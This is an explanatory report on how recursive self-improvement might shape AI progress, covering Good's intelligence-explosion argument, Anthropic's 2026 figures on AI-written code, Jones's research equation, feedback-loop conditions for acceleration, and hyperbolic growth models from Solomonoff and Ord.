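# The shape of AI progress after recursive self-improvement begins

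## Recursive self-improvement, transformative AI and the five shapes

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. People may still take part. The idea is about sixty years old and was speculative for most of that time. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, as AI companies gave their own models a growing share of the programming and experimentation needed to develop the next model.

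Researchers disagree about how recursive self-improvement affects the pace of progress. Progress could keep accelerating, step up once, continue at its old rate, settle into equal yearly gains or fade out. The answer matters mainly because it affects how soon, if ever, we get AI that could change society as much as farming or industry did. Such AI could be a few years away or less if progress keeps accelerating, but this process may never produce it if progress fades out.

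### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good's judgement that such a machine would more probably than not exist by the end of the twentieth century.

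Good's argument has a gap that much of the later literature tries to fill. He gives a reason to think that each machine can design a better one, but no reason to think that each improvement will be as large as the last or come as quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores ten points higher on some test, the next gain is five points, and each gain after that is half the one before. Every machine improves on its maker, as Good supposed, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points. An explosion needs a further premise about the size and timing of the improvements. The philosopher David Chalmers offered one in 2010, the "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether anything like it holds for present-day AI research is an empirical question.

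The meaning of the term has changed over time. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects wordings from more than two dozen publications, including Chalmers's. One of the latest comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories gets a compounding boost. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a still broader definition, which covers everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The broad definition is the useful one here, since one that required an explosion would settle in advance what shape progress takes.

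### What the loop consists of in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Clark published in June 2026, describes the loop from inside a laboratory. Building a leading model takes engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, reading the results, deciding what to try next). In engineering, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

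Running experiments is the next part of the loop. Anthropic gives every new model the same test, in which it must make a program that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so they don't carry over to real training runs. The test is still a small version of the loop, because code that trains models faster brings the next model sooner or more cheaply.

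Models are weakest at judging what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the human researcher was about to go off course, and asked models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. People still choose the problems and decide what counts as success. Clark expects this to change soon, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his estimate of a better than 60% chance that some model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

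In rough outline, each pass around the loop begins with a model writing and testing improvements to the training process. The improved process yields a stronger model, which takes over more of the next round. Ord calls the time one pass takes the generation time. It depends on the kind of improvement, ranging from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, through months for better training, to decades for a new way of making chips.

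### Direct and indirect loops

AI working on AI is only one of the feedback loops behind AI progress. Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2025 report for Convergence Analysis, *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, calls it the direct loop and distinguishes it from indirect loops that run through the rest of society. One indirect loop is financial. A better model earns revenue and attracts investors, and the company uses the money to buy more chips and train a better model. Another is scientific, as advances in science improve the tools and methods that AI researchers use. A third is political, as a government or company that sees a rival pulling ahead spends more to keep up. These indirect loops existed before any AI system could do research, and they would continue even if none ever did.

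Qureshi argues that the direct loop depends on the indirect ones, and that without new resources and motives from outside, direct self-improvement would probably level off. Others think the direct loop might keep going without them. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Cunningham quotes, describe how this would work. AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs, such as people or chips, is self-sustaining acceleration. Whether it can happen is one of the central open questions in the subject.

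The distinction also matters for interpreting evidence, because we can't tell from faster progress alone which loop is responsible. If a laboratory's rate of progress doubles while its computing budget triples, the larger budget may explain all of the increase.

### Transformative AI, onset and distance

Transformative AI means AI able to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis uses the term to cover several more familiar ones, including artificial general intelligence, human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. These differ greatly, so anyone who uses the term has to choose a threshold for how capable an AI must be to count as transformative. Transformative AI arrives when the first such system exists in a laboratory, though its spread through the economy could take much longer. A short timeline is one on which it arrives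 within ten years. For Qureshi, writing in 2025, that period ended in 2035; counted from December 2026, it ends in December 2036.

Onset is the time at which AI's own contribution begins to change the pace of AI progress noticeably, though people can disagree about what counts as noticeable. OpenAI has written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The website Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If AI's own work accounts for most of that increase, onset has already passed, at least at Anthropic.

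The distance is the factor by which capability must grow to get from onset to threshold. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) used an earlier version of this quantity. Davidson estimated how much more computing it would take to train artificial general intelligence than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. His best guess was a factor of 10,000. Because the distance is a factor, capability has to be measured on a scale where multiplication makes sense.

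### Algorithmic efficiency, effective compute and the ECI

The usual candidate is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If a laboratory can match last year's model with a sixth of the computing power, A has risen sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives sixfold as its central estimate for one year of progress, though its estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

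Effective compute is the physical computing used in training, F, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. A laboratory that triples its computing while its algorithms become twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. This definition simplifies by treating better algorithms and more chips as interchangeable. Ho and colleagues say an algorithmic improvement might save a larger share of the computing in a huge training run than in a small one, but they lack the data to check.

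Neither quantity measures directly what a model can do. For that, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, but a single benchmark is informative only for a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. It combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The central assumption is an S-shaped curve:

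score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the equation to all the results gives a value of C for every model, including models never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

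Ho and colleagues, who describe the method behind the ECI, found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This can be written as C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the slope and b rises as algorithms improve. With algorithms held fixed, each doubling of training compute therefore raises capability by the same amount. Setting b equal to k log A gives C = k log(A × F), where A × F is effective compute. The ECI is therefore the logarithm of effective compute, up to a choice of units.

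### The five shapes

For the simplest comparison, let A be capability itself, measured in the same proportional units and equal to 1 at onset. Suppose A had been doubling every year until then.

Progress from that point is explosive if the proportional growth rate keeps rising until it reaches some limit. A one-time jump raises either the level of capability or the pace of progress once, with no further acceleration. Sustained progress continues at the same proportional rate as before onset. Linear progress adds the same absolute amount to A each year, so the proportional growth rate falls. When progress stalls, gains shrink towards zero and capability levels off.

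| Shape | A at onset and in each of the next four years | The same values counted in doublings (log₂ A) |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive | 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024 | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 |
| One-time jump in level | 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| One-time jump in pace | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Sustained | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Linear | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 1.6, 2, 2.3 |
| Stalled | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 |

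Most of this taxonomy comes from Qureshi, whose summary for Convergence Analysis mentions super-exponential growth, a one-time step change in the rate of improvement, a continuation of current rates, and a plateau. The linear shape comes from the equations that Ord and others use. Other shapes are also possible. For example, the series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 grows by a larger amount each year but by a smaller percentage, so it falls between linear and sustained growth.

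The explosive, sustained and linear series are all at 2 after one year. They first differ in the second year, when they reach 8, 4 and 3 respectively. Telling them apart would take longer with noisy measurements.

The two kinds of jump also diverge over time. A jump in level happens if, for example, AI systems work through a backlog of known inefficiencies and then return to the old rate of discovery. Capability in the table then stays four times higher than on the sustained path, a permanent head start of two years. A jump in pace happens if AI speeds up every later year's research by the same factor. The lead over the sustained path is then twofold after one year and sixteenfold after four, and it keeps widening. In Ord's example, a tenfold jump in pace turns A(t), the path that human researchers would have followed, into A(10t), so each calendar year brings a decade of progress. The curve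 keeps its basic form, but the dangers can still be severe.

This report uses "sustained" only for progress at an unchanged proportional pace, and calls continued acceleration "explosive". Other writers use "sustained" for continued acceleration. Qureshi uses it in both senses, writing of direct self-improvement strong enough to "sustain" current rates of progress and also of "a sustained period of continuous acceleration".

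### Why the shape depends on the scale

Ord uses chess to illustrate the problem. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially, and both descriptions are correct.

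If A grows exponentially, then dA/dt = kA, where k is now the constant growth rate. Let B be the logarithm of A. Its rate of change is (dA/dt)/A, which equals k, so B climbs in a straight line. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect on all the shapes. The sustained series rises in equal steps, and the linear series rises in shrinking steps. Counted in doublings, the explosive series triples, then doubles, then rises by two thirds, so its proportional growth is falling and it would no longer qualify as explosive. But Ord shows that a curve that would reach infinity within a finite time on the original scale also does so on the logarithmic scale.

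Since the ECI is a logarithmic scale, a straight line on it means exponential growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 capability units a year. With their average value for the slope k, 0.168, that corresponds to effective compute growing about 26-fold a year. They also related capability to METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. On the same trend, the time horizon grows 7.6-fold a year. So one forecaster can call the trend linear and another can call it sustained exponential growth, even if both expect the same of next year's models.

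Conversion between scales is also imprecise. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three Meta model families and got values from 0.12 to 0.20. On their figures, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above the original GPT-4. That gap corresponds to a factor of about 190 in effective compute if k is 0.20, and about 6,300 if k is 0.12. Any conversion from ECI points to a multiple of A has this uncertainty.

A jump in pace also looks different on the two scales. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. On the index, this is a bend between two straight lines. In effective compute, it is a change from roughly 8-fold growth a year to roughly 60-fold, using k = 0.168 and the two slopes that Ho and colleagues measured, because doubling the slope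 of a logarithm squares the yearly multiple. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several candidate curves, including a hyperbola, which is a form of explosive growth. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines predicted unseen data best, which is the pattern expected from a jump in pace, whatever its cause.

Progress can look stalled when the measure has a ceiling. If a system fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000, the number of tasks per failure grows tenfold each time, but a chart of the success rate flattens out as it goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. Ord notes that the time horizon behaves somewhat like tasks per failure, because it could in principle go to infinity once a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the system still lacked other skills, such as learning from few examples.

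There is no strong reason to treat any of these scales as the true one. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this even spacing comes from the assumed S-shaped curve, and a different curve could fit the benchmark results about as well and space the models differently. Effective compute has a firmer physical meaning, but a model with ten times as much of it isn't obviously ten times as capable. The names of the five shapes therefore depend on a choice of scale, and here they describe progress in A. A forecast of "linear progress on the ECI" is then a forecast of sustained progress. Progress that is linear in A would appear on the index as a slowdown.

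### Anthropic's three futures

Favaro and Clark end their essay for Anthropic with three futures of their own. In one, the trend stalls, either because research judgement doesn't emerge from larger models or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely and include it for completeness. In another, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results, and efficiency gains compound. They think the evidence points to this future. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends on the supply of computing power.

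These futures differ mainly in who does the work, and only the stall corresponds to a single shape. Compounding gains under human direction could mean sustained progress, a jump in pace or, for a time, explosive growth. Favaro and Clark point to a constraint on these gains from Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Human review of code had already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic. Full automation would remove that bottleneck but wouldn't guarantee explosive growth. A fully automated laboratory would still follow the linear series if each further gain in A became harder to find exactly as fast as its AI researchers improved.

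## How the strength of the feedback loop decides the shape

Once AI systems do research, better systems do more of it, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Economists have measured this rising difficulty in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Most current models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe it.

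### Jones's equation

The equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's theory, A is the level of technology in the whole economy and L is the number of researchers. For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the research labour that goes into raising it. The constant δ reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. People who work at the same time try some of the same ideas and lose time to coordination. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

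The exponent β, which is greater than 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers could make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If β is 0.5, the proportional growth rate that a fixed team can achieve halves each time A quadruples.

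A fixed team therefore can't keep up exponential progress. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ L^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. In the long run, then,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the percentage gain in A from one percent more research effort. In the worked example, A doubled every year before onset. That required research effort to double every year if returns were 1, or to grow about 41% a year if returns were 2.

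### Replacing the researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware H. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = H·A. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff took the same step in 1985, in equations for AI labour that speeds up the improvement of computer chips. Putting H·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ (H·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ H^λ A^(1+λ−β)

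Since δ and H don't change, they combine into one constant, k. This leaves dA/dt = kA^p, with

p = 1 + λ − β

The proportional growth rate is kA^(p−1), which rises as A grows if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1. And p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns to research exceed 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call this ratio r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Ord uses r for the exponent p, which is a different quantity but crosses 1 at the same point.

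Replacing human researchers with AI adds λ to the exponent p. If λ and β are both 1, a fixed team of human researchers produces linear progress (p = 0), while AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips produce exponential progress (p = 1).

The returns to research determine whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If returns are 2 and λ is 1, then β is 0.5, p is 1.5 and each doubling of A takes about 71% as long as the one before. With the same returns, if heavy duplication lowers λ to 0.4, then β is 0.2, p is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 87% as long, so progress still accelerates, but more gently.

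The substitution L = H·A has two weaknesses. First, A must measure how efficiently AI researchers run, but most measurements of algorithmic progress concern how efficiently developers can train a model. Tadepalli uses running efficiency for this reason. Second, the substitution counts only extra copies of equally able researchers. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes each copy more intelligent.

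### Slowing, exponential and accelerating progress

Eth and Davidson illustrate the three regimes with a toy model. At first, the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers than the first, and the regime depends on how many more.

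| Regime | Papers needed for each of the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes | Returns to research (λ/β) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Exponential | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 | 1.42 |

The last two columns follow from Jones's equation. Output is proportional to the number of researchers, so λ is 1, and each doubling of A multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by 2^β. In the top row that multiple is 3, so β is about 1.58.

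Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Progress still accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because the workforce doubles each time.

Progress in this regime can still be very fast, even as it slows. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the returns to research are 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but five doublings, a thirtyfold gain, still take only about 300 days. With returns of 3, five doublings take about 73 days.

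The slowing regime includes linear progress. If each doubling took four times as much work as the last, p would be 0 and the doublings in the toy model would take 2, 4 and 8 months. If the work per doubling rises even faster, p is negative and the absolute gains shrink as well. But A never levels off while p is constant, because it grows without limit even when p is negative. A stall requires something to change along the way, such as p falling as A approaches a ceiling. A one-time jump also requires a change, either in k or in A itself.

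### How many researchers can work at once

A constant λ implies, implausibly, that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. Some steps in AI research must happen in order too, since parts of a training run depend on earlier parts. A million AI researchers would also need to divide up the work and learn from one another's results.

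Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better tools, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without starting a lasting acceleration.

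If the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once grows only with the square root of A, λ adds 0.5 instead of 1 to the exponent in the accelerating row of the table. This reduces p from 1.42 to 0.92, and progress slows.

It is unclear how much this limit matters in practice. Trammell thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records. The limit also applies only to gains from adding more AI researchers. Better judgement in each one could speed up research even if their number stayed the same.

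### Adding up the loops

Jones's equation with L = H·A assumes that AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition. It represents the process as a diagram, with an arrow wherever one quantity affects another. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops that lead from A back to its own rate of improvement add up to more than 1.

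In the simplest version there are two loops. One runs directly from A to dA/dt, because past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are. In Jones's equation its strength is 1 − β. The other runs through AI capability. Let a be the percentage gain in capability from one percent more algorithmic efficiency, and b the percentage gain in dA/dt from one percent more capability. The condition is

(1 − β) + a × b > 1

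With β at 0.6, the direct loop has a strength of 0.4. If a is 2 and b is 0.25, the capability loop adds 0.5, which brings the total to 0.9, and progress slows. Raising b to 0.35 increases the total to 1.1, and progress accelerates.

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, a × b equals λ and the sum of the loops is 1 + λ − β, which equals p. The sum is therefore a version of p that also applies while people still do part of the work.

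Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition so that the returns to research appear in it:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to A > 1

While people do most of the research, better AI adds little to the total effort. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only 0.25%, the returns to research would have to exceed 4 for progress to accelerate. AI can therefore contribute to its own improvement for years without causing any acceleration. Two of the economists who wrote the paper explain in a note for METR that this is why they study the strength of the feedback and don't use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They regard the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop.

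The condition concerns only the abilities that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, so that A accelerates, but each one percent rise in A reduces the elasticity of broad capability to A by 0.3%, perhaps because data on other kinds of work are scarce. The sum for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so its growth slows even as algorithmic efficiency accelerates. This matters because transformative AI needs more than skill at improving algorithms.

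### Why automating all research isn't enough

Full automation of research doesn't close the gap in Good's argument, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. It lets AI make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost, but it doesn't change how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress can therefore slow even in a fully automated laboratory, which is the case described in the slowing row of the table.

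Research also needs chips to run experiments. If labour, human or AI, contributes only half of research effort and experiments on a fixed stock of chips contribute the rest, the returns to research must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, even when AI does all the labour.

Full automation may not be necessary either. Tadepalli treats research as a collection of tasks, some of which only people can do at first. The usual equation implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

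In Tadepalli's model, progress in A has two effects. A one percent rise in A increases the research output of each chip by η percent on tasks that AI can already do, and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. A number σ between 0 and 1 measures how far it does so. Lasting acceleration then requires both

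λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first condition is the familiar one, with η included because a one percent rise in A may raise AI labour by more or less than one percent. The second requires automation to spread fast enough. The lower of the two quantities determines long-run growth, so a large surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

Each condition rules out a different failure. If AI becomes more efficient but takes over no new tasks, the tasks left to humans limit total research effort. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of tasks, for example, people concentrate on the last 10%, and even an unlimited supply of AI labour can raise total effort no more than a hundredfold. If AI instead takes over more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to be spread over more tasks. When AI labour amounts to ten times human labour, total effort can't exceed eleven times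 the human level, however many tasks AI can do.

AI never takes over every task in this model, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough. When σ is 0.5 and λ equals β, that requires each doubling of A to cut that share by more than 29%.

### Revenue, chips and data

All these conditions hold hardware fixed. In the financial loop, however, chips and data are no longer outside inputs, because better models help pay for them. The same reasoning applies to the whole economy, where greater output pays for more investment.

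Cunningham and colleagues identify three channels in this larger system. The first is the capability loop already described. In the second, revenue pays for training compute and data, which raise capability directly. In the third, revenue pays for chips that run experiments and AI researchers, which speeds up algorithmic progress. They scale the condition so that the combined strength of the three channels must exceed 1.

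As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first channel contributes 0.6. Suppose also that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.3%, and that spending on chips and data rises in proportion. If 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 1%, the second channel contributes 0.3. If 1% more chips for research speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.4%, and each percent of that speed-up eventually raises capability by 1%, the third contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The total is 1.02, so progress accelerates, although no channel could achieve this alone.

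If the second channel were strong enough by itself, better models could pay for ever larger ones while people went on designing the algorithms.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the general theory for an economy with several research sectors that help one another. Two sectors that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. Suppose that improving either software or hardware by 1% raises its own yearly gain by 0.8% and the other's by 0.4%. Each sector alone has an exponent of 0.8, so its growth slows. But when both improve by 1%, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.2%, which is more than 1%, so growth accelerates. With many sectors, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1, and in this example it is 1.2.

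Economic loops add to this effect, as higher output pays for more research in every sector. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because hardware research has shown much weaker diminishing returns than other sectors. In a separate simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

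The 13% figure is low largely because Davidson and colleagues assume that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour (σ = 1 in Tadepalli's notation). They acknowledge that bottlenecks from human-only tasks are important. With such bottlenecks, each addition to the stock of AI workers would raise output by less, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the steep part of the curve.

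Other work supports the view that loops outside AI research matter. In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise economic growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not produce it on its own.

The loops also run at different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one through algorithms. Tadepalli leaves out hardware growth because chips are unlikely to be part of the loop over a short period. Economic loops could therefore make a slowing process accelerate, but perhaps not soon after onset.

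### Passing through several shapes

Each example so far has used a fixed value of p, but p depends on elasticities that change as A grows. At first p is likely to rise, because more capable AI takes on a larger share of research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

Eth and Davidson expect a physical limit on what any algorithm can achieve with a given amount of hardware. At that limit p, the returns to research, is zero. If p starts above 1, it must therefore drop below 1 at some point, and progress then slows instead of accelerating. The limit may lie far above the first fully automated systems, in which case a great deal of progress could come first. Shortages of data or computing power, or rapid gains that affect only one part of the training process, could lower p much earlier.

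For this reason Tadepalli distinguishes local acceleration, where p is above 1 at the current level of A, from lasting acceleration, where p stays above 1 however large A becomes. We can directly observe only local acceleration, because a claim of lasting acceleration is a prediction about elasticities at levels of A that nobody has reached.

The shapes can follow one another, as in this worked example. Suppose A equals 1 at onset and takes a year to double, and p is 1.5 until A reaches 8, then 1 until A reaches 32, and 0 after that.

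| Range of A | p | Shape | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1.5 | Explosive | 12, 8.5, 6 |
| 8 to 32 | 1 | Exponential | 5, 5 |
| 32 to 128 | 0 | Linear | 7.2, 14.5 |

Capability grows 128-fold in just under five years. Someone who measured progress for the first two years would find it accelerating and might forecast an endless explosion. Measuring only the third year would show steady exponential growth, and by the fifth year progress would be linear. Each description would be accurate for its period, but the total gain depends on how far A rises before p falls, which none of these measurements would show.

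## Explosive growth

As long as p stays above 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. These times add up to a finite total, so the equation dA/dt = kA^p implies that A will pass every finite level before a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The prediction is still worth working through because it requires more than p being above 1, and its conditions help identify what would end an explosion.

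### Solving the equation

Putting everything that involves A on one side gives

A^(−p) dA = k dt

Integrating from onset, where t is 0 and A is 1, gives

1 − A^(−(p−1)) = (p − 1)kt

and therefore

A(t) = 1 / (1 − (p − 1)kt)^(1/(p−1))

The expression in the outer brackets starts at 1 and falls steadily, reaching zero at

t* = 1 / ((p − 1)k)

As t approaches t*, A grows without limit. On a chart, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at t*, called a vertical asymptote. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

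In the worked example, A doubles in the first year. If p is 1.5, k is about 0.59 and the asymptote is 3.4 years after onset. A reaches 1,000 after 3.3 years. The next thousandfold gain takes 38 days, and the one after that takes 29 hours.

With smaller values of p, the same first year leads to a much slower explosion.

| p | Years until A reaches 1,000 | Years until the asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | none |
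| 1.1 | 7.4 | 14.9 |
| 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When p is 1.1, A reaches 1,000 less than three years sooner than under ordinary exponential growth, and the asymptote is then still more than seven years away. A forecast that only concerns the first thousandfold gain depends more on how far p is above 1 than on whether it is above 1.

### Solomonoff's example

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff devised an early model of this kind. In Ord's simplified version, which is the case p = 2, engineers double the speed of computers every two years until AI systems running on those computers take over their work. The first doubling after that takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 4, so infinitely many doublings occur by the end of year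 4.

The original model is more gradual, because AI systems join the human researchers instead of replacing them at a stroke. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, uses two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, x is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. While c stays at 1, the constant 0.173 makes x double every four years, which was roughly the trend at the time.

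More spending adds researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending then buys more researchers. By Solomonoff's figures, c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if the budget, R, is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff expected that by about 2025 ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million, and assumed that people would spend $10 million a year on them. These figures correspond to the eleven-year case. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high", since infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

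### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula, which economists chose partly for convenience. Let dA/dt be any positive function of A, written f(A). Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed for A to climb from 1 to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A = 1 upwards

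There is an asymptote if this integral is finite. Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. Some functions meet only the second of these conditions, and the simplest is

dA/dt = A log A

Let B be the logarithm of A. Under this equation, the rate of change of B is (dA/dt)/A, which equals log A, or B itself. B therefore grows exponentially, and A grows doubly exponentially. If A starts at 2 (at 1 its logarithm would be zero and it would not grow) and the unit of time is chosen so that B doubles every year, A reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first four years. After ten years it has 309 digits, but it remains finite at every later date.

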